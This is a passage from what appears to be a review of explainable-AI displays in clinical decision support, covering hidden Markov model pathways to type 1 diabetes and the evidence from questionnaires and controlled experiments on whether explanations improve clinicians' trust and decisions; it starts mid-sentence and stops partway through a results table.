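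A model with too few states can hide a pathway. A two-state model could separate children with antibodies from those without, but every child would follow the same route. In a forward chain, the GADA-first pathway alone uses three states. A model with only eight states in total might have to fit the GADA-first children into other pathways and treat some of their results as noise.

A model with too many states can show an extra pathway that reflects its assumptions rather than the disease. Suppose all children develop only GADA, half at around age two and half at around age eight. A single healthy state with a constant rate of leaving fits these ages badly. A larger model could improve the fit by giving the late group its own healthy state and its own GADA state. The waterfall would then show two pathways with the same antibodies in the same order. They might be two forms of the disease, or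 they might appear only because the constant rate was a poor assumption.

In *User-driven Analysis of Longitudinal Health Data with Hidden Markov Models*, Kwon (2020) suggests using DPVis to decide whether to change the number of states. A clinical researcher could compare the waterfalls for 10, 11, 12 and 13 states and check whether the same children stay grouped together. This is safer than choosing the picture that makes the most medical sense, which would favour pathways researchers already expect.

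### Eleven people who never left the no-antibody state

Some people seemed to have developed diabetes without ever having antibodies. The researchers used the sequence finder to look for everyone who started and ended in state 0, and found 11 people, diagnosed at about ten years old on average. But six had developed the antibody IAA at some point.

Kwon and colleagues suggest that the last antibody test may have been wrong, or that these people had a form of the disease that depends on something missing from the data, possibly ZnT8A, a fourth antibody that the model did not include. The model may also have treated real positive results as false alarms. Many of these people's visits had a noticeable posterior probability for states other than 0, which the dot's colour did not show.

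The rule against moving back to an earlier state could also contribute. Damage to the insulin-producing cells may be permanent, but antibodies can disappear. The review *Research progress and application prospects of multi-omics integration strategies* cites a study of young people who progressed to diabetes. In DAISY, one of the studies that supplied data for the HMM, 39% of those with multiple antibodies went back to one or none before diagnosis, compared with 10% in a separate screening study.

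The HMM can represent some of these losses as forward moves, such as the loss of IAA between states 6 and 7. But a child in state 1 who loses every antibody can't return to state 0, so the model has to treat the negative tests as errors, keep the child in state 0 throughout, or move the child along the chain to state 3, the start of another pathway.

### Do the pathways predict diabetes?

All 559 people developed diabetes, so their pathways could not show who was at risk. In *Progression of type 1 diabetes from latency to symptomatic disease*, Kwon, Anand and colleagues (2022) applied the same model to 2,145 people from five studies who had tested positive at least once. They then measured how many remained free of diabetes five years after entering a pathway's first antibody-positive state.

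| Pathway | Developed diabetes | No diagnosis during the study | Free of diabetes after five years (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple antibodies first | 256 | 483 | 40% (35–47) |
| IAA first | 273 | 257 | 62% (57–67) |
| GADA first | 114 | 762 | 88% (85–91) |

The multiple-first pathway has the worst five-year result in the table, yet only 35% of its members developed diabetes, compared with 52% on the IAA-first pathway. These results seem contradictory, probably because the five-year figures leave out people who never left a no-antibody state. Those without a diagnosis included 874 such people, each of whom had tested positive at least once. The model had treated their positive results as noise, as it might with the patient in the invented example.

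The pathways may provide information that a current antibody test does not. People in states 7 and 10 usually test positive for both GADA and IA-2A, and they entered those states at similar ages (medians of 7.6 and 7.1 years). But those in state 10, on the GADA-first pathway, developed diabetes more slowly (p = .007). This difference would not be visible in a display that showed only the latest results.

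However, the five-year figures also rely on hindsight, because the researchers used later tests to help assign each person to a pathway. Parents can't be certain of their child's pathway when they learn of a first positive test. The researchers therefore calculated how often children with each combination of antibodies were on each pathway at different ages. More than 60% of children with only GADA were on the GADA-first pathway. Children with both GADA and IA-2A were mostly on the multiple-first pathway at age two, but mostly on the GADA-first pathway from age four.

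### Antibody levels and a different grouping

The HMM received only positive or negative results, not the level of each antibody. Kwon, Achenbach and colleagues (2022), in *Islet Autoantibody Levels Differentiate Progression Trajectories*, kept the three pathways but coloured the dots in the waterfall by level instead of by state. Among children the HMM had placed in state 1 between the ages of one and two, IAA was at its highest level in 59% of visits by those who later developed diabetes and 8% of visits by those who did not. The researchers say the findings still need testing on an independent group.

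Ghalwash, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Phenotyping of Presymptomatic Type 1 Diabetes Using Longitudinal Autoantibody Profiles*, used the same five studies but no hidden states. Their program compared the antibody histories of every pair of children, taking into account the type of antibody and the child's age, and grouped the most similar ones. It found five main groups among 1,845 children:

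| Typical history | Children | Developed diabetes within five years |
|---|---|---|
| One antibody, often temporary | 1,075 | 1.6% |
| Late, lasting GADA | 168 | 10.5% |
| Lasting GADA and IA-2A, with IAA often lost | 464 | 30.9% |
| Lasting IAA and GADA, with IA-2A rare | 49 | 39.1% |
| IAA, then GADA and IA-2A soon after | 89 | 69.9% |

The program also found 18 smaller groups that were stable when the researchers repeated the analysis on random samples, so three is not the only defensible number of routes to diabetes. Both methods, however, find many children whose brief positive results carry little risk, and both find slower progression when GADA comes first.

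The HMM and the newer grouping differ on which children are at the highest risk. In the HMM, they are children who start with multiple antibodies, whereas in the newer grouping they are children who develop IAA first and the others soon after. These groups may overlap, because the three antibodies appeared at median ages of 1.6, 1.9 and 2.1 years in the newer grouping's highest-risk group, and a child with long gaps between visits could easily seem to develop all three at once. Ghalwash and colleagues had no outside data on which to repeat their analysis.

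*Stratifying risk for onset of type 1 diabetes* (2022) also groups children by the timing, type and level of their antibodies. For children who develop GADA first, *Predictors of Transitions From GADA as the Initial Autoantibody to Multiple Autoantibodies* presents a model that estimates the time until they have multiple antibodies or diabetes. Clinicians can use this estimate more easily than a pathway that becomes clear only later.

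### What nine researchers thought of DPVis

The DPVis team held four workshops in the United States and Europe between October 2018 and October 2019. Two of the lead authors operated the tool while clinical researchers interpreted the patterns and suggested what to try next. This is a good way to explore data together, but it can't show whether the researchers could have used DPVis on their own.

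The team then interviewed nine workshop participants for about an hour each. Five were practising physicians, and the others had degrees in statistics, computer science or industrial engineering. All had some experience with HMMs and visualisation, so they probably found the tool easier than most clinicians would.

They said DPVis made the analysis easier. One said the same work would be "definitely doable" without it, but very difficult. Another liked being able to remove one of the original studies and see whether a pattern remained, which is a useful check when hospitals have tested children at different intervals. The waterfall and feature matrix were the most popular views.

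Participants also needed time to learn the display. One did not know at first where to look to understand the states, and another warned that the display could mislead people unfamiliar with the algorithm. Although the model is readable, one participant said that "states seem like black boxes". All nine said they understood DPVis by the end of the workshops, but the team did not test this with questions that had known answers.

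Two participants wanted to define their own states and see how well the data fitted them. Others asked for automatic outlier detection and statistical tests of differences between subgroups. Such tests would need care, because a user who tries 50 subgroups will probably find a few "significant" differences by chance.

One participant wanted to show patients how their own line on the waterfall compared with other patients' lines. Nobody tested this or any other use in patient care, and the interviews recorded only participants' opinions of the tool. In 2022, Kwon and colleagues still described a tool for assessing individual patients as future work.

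### Newer progression displays

*ThreadStates* (Wang, Mazor and colleagues, 2021) gives users more control over the states. Users first interpret and refine them with a matrix and a scatter plot, then examine the transitions in flow diagrams. This comes close to what the DPVis participants wanted, but, as with ViSFA's slider, there is a risk that users will keep adjusting until they see what they expect.

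Li, Liu and Tang (2024) planned *TrajVis*, a tool to help clinicians manage chronic kidney disease, with clinicians and data scientists. It uses a graph-based AI model to infer from patients' records how the disease progresses. They intend it to complement risk calculators such as the Kidney Failure Risk Equations. These calculators give the risk of kidney failure, while a trajectory can also show how the patient reached their current condition.

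*Deep hierarchical subtyping of multi-organ systemic sclerosis trajectories* describes a display for systemic sclerosis, a disease that hardens the skin and can damage internal organs. A deep network turns each patient's record into a path through an abstract space. Unlike an HMM state with a list of antibody probabilities, a position on this path has no direct clinical meaning, so the display finds patients with similar paths and shows how their measurements and affected organs changed over time.

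It also draws the path that the network predicted early on beside the path it calculated after all the visits. The gap between the two shows how much the later visits changed the estimated path for that patient. DPVis could similarly show the pathway the model would have assigned at each visit, which would reveal how early the model can distinguish the three pathways.

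## What interviews, ratings and trust questionnaires can show

All nine researchers who discussed DPVis with its designers said they understood it, but nobody tested whether they did. Most evaluations of explanation interfaces likewise record what people say about a display. Such comments help designers improve the display but provide little evidence about whether it improves care.

### Five common ways to evaluate a display

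| Evaluation | What researchers do | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage scenario | Describe an invented user working through real data | The functions exist and work together | Whether real users would find the same things |
| Case study | Watch one or a few experts explore real records, often with the designers' help | An expert can reach a medically interesting conclusion | How often this happens, and whether the conclusion is right |
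| Expert interview or focus group | Ask people about the display after a demonstration or trial | Misreadings, missing information and reasons for disliking something | Whether people would act as they say |
| Think-aloud session | Ask users to describe their thoughts while they work, or just afterwards | Where users get stuck and how they use each part of the screen | How they would work in silence and in a hurry |
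| Rating scale | Ask everyone the same questions and turn the answers into numbers | Whether users rate one display higher than another | Whether they understood it or decided better |

Usage scenarios are the weakest of these forms of evidence because the designers write both the user's actions and the conclusions, as they did for Jane, the user in RetainVis's scenario. A case study at least records a real clinician's reasoning, but designers usually publish the cases that went well, and VBridge's two cases omit the patients' outcomes.

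Think-aloud sessions can reveal differences in behaviour that an average rating would hide. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by Sivaraman and colleagues in which 24 intensive care clinicians talked through an AI system's treatment recommendations for sepsis. Some ignored the recommendations, some relied on them, some treated them as one more piece of evidence, and some "negotiated" by accepting only parts of a recommendation. An average rating of 3 out of 5 could come from many different mixtures of these groups. However, thinking aloud may make clinicians more careful than they would be on a busy ward.

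### What the scores mean

The System Usability Scale (SUS) consists of ten statements, such as "I thought the system was easy to use", which users rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The odd-numbered statements are positive and the even-numbered ones are negative. Researchers subtract 1 from each odd-numbered answer, subtract each even-numbered answer from 5, add up the results and multiply the total by 2.5. Someone who answers 4 to every positive statement and 2 to every negative one gets 3 points per statement, or 30 in total, which gives a score of 75.

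Scores on the System Usability Scale (SUS) run from 0 to 100, but they aren't percentages. The average across many rated products is about 68, so a score of 50 is poor. SUS has no questions about medical content, so a display that misrepresents the prediction model could score 90 if it is pleasant to use.

The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) measures workload. Users rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance, usually from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning a heavier load. In the full version, users also compare the six items in pairs, and the items they choose more often get more weight. Many studies skip this step and report a plain average, so scores from different papers may not be comparable.

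There is no accepted cut-off for too much workload, and a lower score isn't always better, because clinicians who stop checking the original measurements will also find the task easier. The questionnaire's performance item doesn't reveal this, since it records how well people think they did. Researchers need to measure accuracy separately, as in the AICare study.

Some researchers measure trust with a single question, and others use a long questionnaire. Katzburg, Roimi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Information Relevancy and Interactivity on Intensivists’ Trust*, used 14 items from a questionnaire by Madsen and Gregor, each rated from 1 to 7. Madsen and Gregor distinguish trust based on reasoning from trust based on feeling. The reasoning part covers whether users think they understand the system and think it is technically competent. The feeling part covers users' faith in the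 system and personal attachment to it. Perceived reliability contributes to both.

No point on a trust scale marks the right amount of trust, so an average of 5 out of 7 doesn't show that clinicians trust a system enough. The average is informative only when compared with a score from similar people who used a different display. Questions about understanding measure how well clinicians feel they understand, so a clinician who misreads a SHAP chart with complete confidence would score highly.

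### How researchers usually evaluate explanations

Gambetti and colleagues found 31 studies in which people evaluated explanations in clinical decision support. Sixteen used surveys, five used think-aloud sessions, four used interviews, one used a focus group, and five combined methods. The studies had between 3 and 116 participants, with a median of about 16, and only nine had at least 30.

Clinicians' views were mostly positive in 20 studies, neutral in 11 and negative in none. This is weaker evidence of approval than it seems, partly because a study counted as negative only if clinicians rejected the explanations outright. In one study classed as neutral, 12 radiographers preferred a plain yes-or-no answer to a heatmap. In another, higher ratings of explainability were associated with worse performance.

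Reviews may also overrepresent good results. Gambetti and colleagues included only studies from leading conferences and journals, where failed displays probably appear less often. Designers also tend to test their own work, as they did with RetainVis, VBridge, DPVis and AICare, and participants may be reluctant to criticise a display in front of the people who built it.

*AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* (Wadie, Zakher and colleagues, 2026) reviewed tools closer to everyday practice and found even less evidence about explanations. It examined 20 studies, covering about 78,000 patients, of AI that interprets images taken where patients receive care, such as scans from a handheld ultrasound device.

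| How far the study went | Studies |
|---|---|
| Did not mention explainability | 15 |
| Used explanations during development but did not report showing them to users | 3 |
| Showed explanations to users | 2 |
| Tested whether users understood them | 0 |
| Tested whether they changed decisions | 0 |

One of the two reviewed studies that showed explanations gave radiologists heatmaps of chest X-rays during tuberculosis screening of 25,598 people. With that many X-rays, the researchers could have compared readings with and without the heatmaps. The reviewed tools interpret images instead of patient records, and the review excluded laboratory experiments, so the lack of such comparisons in its studies can't be generalized to the whole field. Still, the review shows that a tool can be used in patient care without anyone checking whether its explanations help.

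Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies, each with at least 30 health professionals. Of these, 33 measured performance, 20 measured attitudes and 18 measured actions, such as accepting the AI's advice. Only five measured all three, so researchers can rarely tell whether a change in attitude went with a change in behaviour. Only two of the 45 took place in real clinical settings.

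### Eleven of twelve cardiologists

A high approval figure can leave out a lot, as a 2026 survey shows. *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection* (Khalid, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses a large set of decision trees to detect abnormal heartbeats. A language model turns the SHAP scores into a short report, which might mention a wide QRS complex (the spike in a heart tracing when the main chambers contract).

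Twelve practising cardiologists read the same reports in random order and rated five statements. Eleven agreed that the report "increases trust", and one was neutral. Ten found the explanation of an abnormal beat clear, nine would be comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid, and seven thought it could provide new insights.

Eleven out of 12 is 91.7%, but the exact 95% interval runs from 61.5% to 99.8%. To find the lower limit, suppose that only 61.5% of all cardiologists would agree. The chance that at least 11 of 12 randomly chosen cardiologists agree is then

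12 × 0.615¹¹ × 0.385 + 0.615¹² ≈ 0.025

If the true share of cardiologists who agree were at the interval's lower limit, the chance of 11 or more of the 12 agreeing would be 2.5%. At the upper limit, the chance of 11 or fewer agreeing would also be 2.5%. If 110 of 120 cardiologists had agreed, the percentage would be the same, but the interval would run from about 85% to 96%. The interval for being comfortable using the system is 42.8% to 94.5%, so the survey can't rule out that fewer than half of cardiologists would be comfortable using it.

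These intervals assume a random sample and account only for chance in who was asked. Cardiologists who agree to review an AI system may be more enthusiastic than their colleagues. The wording may also have raised the figure, because people tend to agree with positive statements.

The main problem is that nobody rated the system without the report, and a larger survey would not solve this. Suppose a second group of 12 had seen only the predictions, and ten of them had said they trusted the system. That would be one fewer than with the report, a difference that could easily be chance. The cardiologists who agreed were also estimating how their own trust had changed, which people are often poor at.

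The survey also didn't measure behaviour, since the cardiologists didn't make diagnoses with and without the report for comparison. Both example reports in the paper explain correct predictions. Khalid and colleagues acknowledge that the survey measured perceptions and doesn't establish clinical benefit. However, the 12 opinions they collected can't support their conclusion elsewhere in the paper that the reports "technically resolve the black box issue".

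### A display of the model's features that lowered trust

Katzburg and colleagues did use comparison groups. They asked 47 critical care physicians from five Israeli hospitals to assess three patients who might have bacteraemia, meaning bacteria in the blood. Each physician read a case, explored a simulated prediction system, asked for its prediction and said whether they agreed. All of them could see the same charts of ten measurements over time. The researchers randomly assigned each physician to one of three versions of a table beside the charts:

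- the values of the ten features that the model ranked as most important
- the values that clinicians normally use, with their normal ranges
- the same clinical values, which the physician had to type in first.

The number of predictions that physicians agreed with did not differ between versions. On the questionnaire, however, those who saw the model's features reported less trust in the system (p = .05). They rated its technical competence lower, but not its reliability or how well they understood it. Katzburg and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar features confused physicians and reminded them that the system was a black box.

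Another explanation is that these physicians missed the usual values and normal ranges, which the other groups had. Their version showed the model's features instead. Adding the features to the usual table would have been a fairer test of an explanation, and closer to what VBridge does.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. The estimated differences were 2.7 points for trust and 4.5 for technical competence, on a scale from 1 to 7 where the largest possible difference is 6. But these are not simple differences between the groups' average scores, because the regression also adjusted for physicians' ratings of how relevant and interactive the display was. The version they saw could have influenced those ratings.

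Typing in the values did not raise trust, but physicians who rated the system as more interactive trusted it more. People who like a system often rate everything about it highly, so this correlation doesn't mean that adding interactive features would raise trust.

The lack of a difference in agreement isn't strong evidence either. Each group had only 15 or 16 physicians, and each physician could agree between zero and three times. All the predictions were correct, so physicians could also agree with them simply because they had read the charts well.

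Panigutti and colleagues found the opposite with Doctor XAI. Its explanations moved people's estimates towards the prediction but didn't significantly change their stated trust. Together, these experiments suggest that a questionnaire is a poor substitute for observing what clinicians do.

### When an average hides opposite reactions

Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, tested CORONET, a tool that helps decide whether to admit a patient with cancer and covid-19. It gives a score from 0 to 3 and recommends admission for scores above 1. Twenty-three health professionals each assessed ten invented patients. They saw only the score and recommendation for the first five. For the other five, they also saw a SHAP bar chart and a plot of earlier patients with their scores and outcomes.

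Beforehand, 20 of the 23 participants wanted to know which features contributed to a recommendation, and 22 wanted to know how uncertain it was. Most later found the bar chart easy to interpret. But adding the explanation did not significantly change their trust, satisfaction, understanding or willingness to use the tool.

Individual answers changed in both directions:

| Change after adding the explanation | Better | Worse |
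|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the output | 34% | 23% |
| Help in making safe decisions | 26% | 26% |
| Reassurance when the tool agreed with them | 22% | 35% |
| Help when unsure what to do | 52% | 22% |

The last row came closest to a significant improvement (p = .056). Wysocki and colleagues conclude that explanations help some professionals and hinder others, perhaps by overloading them or by giving reasons that differ from their own. This is plausible, but people often give slightly different answers when asked the same question twice. A comparison group that rated the score alone twice would have shown how much of the change in ratings was noise.

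Everyone also saw the explanations second, so practice or fatigue could have affected the ratings. The researchers expected the questionnaire to take about 30 minutes, but nine people finished in under 15 and spent less than six minutes on all ten patients. Some may have hardly looked at the explanations. That could well happen in a hospital too, but it makes the study a weak test of how explanations affect people who read them.

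### Counting the studies on trust

For their 2024 systematic review, *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust*, Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues screened 778 articles and found ten that measured how explanations affected clinicians' trust. A later review by Jackson and colleagues covers studies up to May 2025 and also includes related attitudes, such as confidence in the AI.

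| Effect of explanations | Rosenbacke and colleagues, search to March 2023 | Jackson and colleagues, search to May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Trust rose | 5 | 4 |
| No effect found | 3 | 3 |
| Trust fell | 0 | 3 |
| Rose or fell, depending on the explanation | 2 | – |

Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that most studies suggest explanations can raise trust. But counting studies gives the smallest, with two physicians, the same weight as the largest, with 295. One of the three studies counted as showing no effect might be better described as inconclusive, as it is in the review's discussion. Researchers also measured trust differently, using interviews or scales of five, six, seven or ten points. One team used radiologists' confidence as a stand-in for trust.

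Some of the positive results have the same weakness as the cardiologist survey. For instance, about 70% of participants in a study of pathology images agreed that explanations had increased their trust. By contrast, a study in which 223 physicians saw X-rays with and without annotations found little or no effect on trust.

Only three of the ten studies used tables of patient data, as most of the interfaces described here do. Two of these found that trust could rise or fall depending on the explanation. The third reported that trust increased, but did not clearly state how many clinicians took part or how it measured trust.

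Jackson and colleagues included only studies with at least 30 participants. Explanations increased trust in four studies, reduced it in three and had no effect in three. In their abstract, they nevertheless say that explanations increased trust, which is more positive than these results support.

The content of the explanation may account for some of the disagreement. Gambetti and colleagues describe an experiment by Hur and colleagues (2025) in which 63 clinicians saw predictions of how much blood a patient would need during chest surgery. The predictions came alone, with a SHAP chart, or with a SHAP chart and a clinical explanation. Trust, satisfaction and acceptance were significantly higher with the clinical explanation than with the other two versions. This fits the earlier finding that clinicians want context that attribution scores lack. However, clinical wording could also make a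 wrong prediction more convincing.

Most questionnaires also record only a first impression. One completed after three simulated patients, for example, can't show how trust changes with use. *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, a study of critical care clinicians in Australia, links initial trust to how useful a tool seems and later trust to how useful it proves. Haas and colleagues' interviewees said trust would grow through consistent performance and experience with real cases. Clinicians in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a study of HIV care, wanted to use the system alongside their own judgement for a while before relying on it.

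### When higher trust is an improvement

Higher trust is an improvement only if the model is trustworthy, so Jackson and colleagues recommend aiming for "appropriate trust", where clinicians accept advice only when trust in it is warranted. None of the ten studies in Rosenbacke and colleagues' review tried to establish how much trust would be appropriate.

Clinicians may also trust a system for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration*, a rapid review, cites a psychiatric tool that doctors were comfortable using because they were "never surprised" by its recommendations and it explained its reasoning. Doctors find agreement reassuring, but a system that always agrees with them can't correct their mistakes.

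Researchers can get closer to appropriate trust by asking for a rating after each prediction and including some wrong ones. In this invented example, clinicians rate their trust from 1 to 7 for ten predictions, eight right and two wrong:

| Display | Average for right predictions | Average for wrong predictions | Average for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Explanation A | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
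| Explanation B | 5.0 | 2.5 | 4.5 |

Only B helped clinicians tell right predictions from wrong ones. But a study that reported only the overall average would suggest that A raised trust and B had no effect. A study with only correct predictions, like the bacteraemia simulation, would also favour A.

Counting the studies in which trust rose or fell can be misleading, because a fall in trust is desirable when the system's advice is wrong. In two of the three studies where Jackson and colleagues report a fall, it happened when the system explained incorrect advice. A clinician who distrusts a prediction may still follow it, perhaps because overriding it would take longer or be harder to justify to colleagues.

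## Testing whether explanations improve decisions

The most informative test of whether an explanation improves decisions uses the same cases, with known outcomes, in three conditions. Clinicians judge the cases without the model, with the prediction alone, and with the prediction plus its explanation. Comparing the first two conditions shows what the prediction adds, and comparing the last two shows what the explanation adds.

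If researchers leave out the condition that shows the prediction without an explanation, as in the AICare study, they attribute the prediction's effects to the explanation. An experiment with neurosurgeons shows how large this error can be.

### Thirty-five neurosurgeons and 25 brain scans

In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues recruited 35 neurosurgeons in Canada, 21 of them residents still in training. Each looked at up to 25 MRI scans of gliomas, a type of brain tumour, and decided whether the tumour was a glioblastoma (the most aggressive grade) or a lower grade. After answering, they saw the model's prediction and could change their answer. They then saw a heat map of the regions that had most affected the prediction and could change their answer again.

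| Condition | Average accuracy | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Neurosurgeon alone | 82.5% | – |
| With the prediction | 87.7% | +5.2 points (p = .002) |
| With the prediction and heat map | 88.5% | +0.8 points (p = .35) |

Nearly all of the six-point gain in accuracy between the first and last rows (p = .0004) came from the prediction. Researchers who tested only those two conditions would have reported the whole gain as an effect of explainable AI. The model alone was right 88.0% of the time, and neurosurgeons who used it were not significantly more accurate.

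The prediction changed 44 of 759 decisions, 36 of them for the better. The heat map changed 13, nine for the better and four for the worse. If each of those 13 changes had been equally likely to be for the better or for the worse, a split at least this uneven would have occurred about 27% of the time.

There was room for the heat map to do more. After seeing the prediction, the neurosurgeons were still wrong in 105 decisions. In 58 of these the model was right and they had not followed it, and in the other 47 the model was wrong too. After the heat map, 100 decisions were still wrong. (The percentages in the table average over people, six of whom dropped out partway, so they differ slightly from these totals.)

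The researchers had compared 16 explanation methods and picked the one that best matched the network's calculations, so an unfaithful explanation is a less likely reason for this result than usual. The neurosurgeons' comments suggest another reason, which is that the map showed where the model had detected something but not what. One participant wondered whether a highlighted area was dead tissue, then noticed that the map had not highlighted a larger area of dead tissue elsewhere.

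### What 25 cases can show

The researchers chose the scans so that the model made about as many mistakes as usual. This keeps the overall accuracy realistic, but the model was wrong on only three of the 25 scans. If explanations help mainly by exposing wrong predictions, only those three scans could show the benefit. Other experiments deliberately include more wrong predictions, which measures over-reliance better but makes the overall accuracy less realistic.

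Eighteen of the 25 tumours were glioblastomas, so someone who always answered "glioblastoma" would have scored 72%. The neurosurgeons scored 82.5% unaided, which is closer to that baseline than to a perfect score.

### Detecting a rise from 87.7% to 88.5%

The result doesn't rule out a small benefit from the heat map. The researchers calculated from a pilot study that they needed 13 participants, but that was to detect the much larger difference between working alone and working with the prediction.

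Suppose that the heat map really does raise accuracy from 87.7% to 88.5%, and that researchers want an 80% chance of getting a statistically significant result. If every reading is independent, the number of readings they need in each condition is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies, 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance threshold, and 0.84 corresponds to the 80% chance of success (the study's power). With these numbers,

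n = 7.84 × (0.108 + 0.102) / 0.008² ≈ 26,000

The study had 759 decisions per condition. Even if these had been independent, that would have been enough to reliably detect only a rise to about 92% or more. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many readings, because the sample-size formula divides by the square of the difference.

Readings by the same neurosurgeon are not independent, because some neurosurgeons are more accurate than others. The usual correction multiplies the required number of readings by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of readings per person and ρ describes how similar one person's readings are. With 25 readings per person and a ρ of only 0.05, the requirement would grow by a factor of 2.2, to about 57,000 readings, or nearly 2,300 neurosurgeons, in each condition. A similar problem arises when several people read the same difficult scan. Adding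 readers doesn't solve it, because only more scans can show whether the result holds for other patients.

Researchers can reduce these numbers by having the same person judge the same scan in both conditions, which removes differences between people and between scans. If the heat map kept changing decisions at the rate seen here, with nine improvements for every four mistakes, about 3,100 such pairs of judgments would be enough before any correction for similar readings. Researchers can also measure the size of each error instead of counting right and wrong answers. For example, an insulin dose that goes from three units off to one unit off has improved, but would still be counted as wrong.

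### Judging the same patient again

A drawback of repeated readings is that people are often reluctant to reverse an answer they have just given, and the neurosurgeons gave three answers about each scan in quick succession. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate this effect, called anchoring, from the effect of the heat map. Anchoring may partly explain why so few decisions changed.

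The order could matter in a hospital as well. Jackson and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians performed better when they saw the model's recommendation before making their own assessment. Showing the prediction and explanation together from the start might therefore produce different results from revealing them in steps.

In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026), eight clinicians used patient records to choose insulin doses for 40 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. They did this three times, at least a week apart, and the researchers did not tell them that the cases were the same. The explanation listed the ten items that most influenced the suggested dose, such as recent blood sugar readings and earlier injections, and scored pairs of items that acted together.

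| | Without the model | With the suggested dose | With the dose and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average difference from the experts' dose | 1.14 units | 1.01 units | 0.89 units |
| Confidence, 1–10 | 7.18 | 7.79 | 8.49 |

The error fell by 0.13 units with the suggested dose and by another 0.12 with the explanation. Neither reduction was statistically significant on its own, but the combined reduction was (p < .01). These results are consistent with the explanation being useful, but they don't establish that it was.

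Leaving a week between sessions reduces anchoring on earlier answers, but it doesn't reduce the effect of practice. All participants worked without the model first and with the explanation last, when they were dosing the same 40 patients for the third time. Some of the improvement might have come from repeating the task.

The four junior clinicians improved significantly and the four senior ones did not. The researchers take this as a sign that less experienced doctors benefit more, but with four people in each group, the difference could easily be due to chance. A significant result in one group and a non-significant one in the other doesn't show that the groups differ.

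### An explanation adjusted to please doctors

After three experts reviewed early versions of the insulin explanations, the engineers took the unusual step of adding rules that adjusted the scores to better match medical knowledge. For example, one patient's lunchtime insulin had dropped from 6 to 3 units the day before, and blood sugar after lunch had risen. The original explanation presented this combination as lowering the suggested dose. The experts considered that wrong, and the revised explanation presented it as raising the dose.

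The prediction model stayed the same, so if the original score was faithful to it, the new explanation hid a strange response in the model. The adjusted explanations may well have helped with reasoning about insulin, but in that case they worked partly by reminding clinicians of medical knowledge, not by explaining the model.

He and colleagues ran a small test with ten cases in which they shuffled the items and scores so that the explanations made no medical sense. The benefit, measured by combining accuracy and confidence, shrank and in some cases reversed. The content of the explanation therefore seems to matter, not just its presence. But this doesn't show that a sensible explanation adds anything to the prediction, because a nonsensical one can do harm even if a sensible one adds nothing.

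### Giving each condition a fair set of patients

Researchers can avoid repeated readings by dividing the cases into sets and rotating the conditions. This invented plan uses 30 clinicians and three sets of patients:

| | Patient set A | Patient set B | Patient set C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians 1–10 | No model | Prediction | Prediction and explanation |
| Clinicians 11–20 | Prediction | Prediction and explanation | No model |
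| Clinicians 21–30 | Prediction and explanation | No model | Prediction |

Every clinician works in every condition and every patient appears in every condition, but no clinician sees the same patient twice. The researchers would also randomise the order in which each clinician sees the sets of cases, because someone who has already seen explanations may apply what they learned about the model to later cases. This design needs more readings than one in which each clinician judges the same patients in every condition.

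A study of sleep scoring shows what can go wrong without the rotation. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025), eight professional scorers marked arousals, brief disruptions of sleep visible in a recording of brain waves. They received either bare predictions or predictions with explanations, including the model's confidence at each moment and the signals that influenced it. They had this help either from the start or only when checking a recording they had already scored by hand.

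When used as a later check, explained predictions gave a median improvement of about 30% over unexplained ones. The researchers randomised the order of the conditions but used a different patient's recording for each, so the comparison is between two patients as well as two displays. They chose recordings on which the model performed similarly, and some of their measures adjust for its performance, but recordings that are equally hard for the model may not be equally hard for people.

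### Which answer counts as correct

The sleep study's results also depended on which annotations were treated as correct. Scorers did significantly better with the model's help than alone (p = .012) when measured against the annotations in the dataset used to train the model. Their average F1 score was 0.57 both with and without help when measured against a consensus of experts. These comparisons combine predictions shown with and without explanations, so they don't isolate the effect of the explanations.

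With the model's help, the scorers found 84% of the consensus arousals instead of 69%, but the share of their marks that were correct fell from 51% to 44%. They readily added events the model suggested and rarely deleted their own. One interpretation is that, by using the model, they picked up the scoring habits of the people who had labelled its training data.

Neither answer key is neutral. The consensus came largely from the participants' own unaided scoring, which gave that scoring an advantage. The scorers agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would predict, so many of the events probably had no single correct answer.

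The neurosurgeons' task had a more reliable reference standard, tumour grades confirmed by pathologists, than the insulin study, which used the doses that three specialists preferred. A dose closer to theirs is probably better on average, but nobody gave the patients those doses and measured their blood sugar. An explanation adjusted to fit expert opinion might bring clinicians' doses closer to an expert panel's without improving them for patients.

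### When the explanation changes the prediction

In the largest of these experiments, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 American radiologists each diagnose the same 20 cases from scans and a short description, giving 2,020 assessments. They randomly assigned each radiologist to work without help or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. Using separate groups avoids the anchoring and practice effects that could come from repeating the same cases.

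| Group | Radiologists | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no help (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 24 | – | – |
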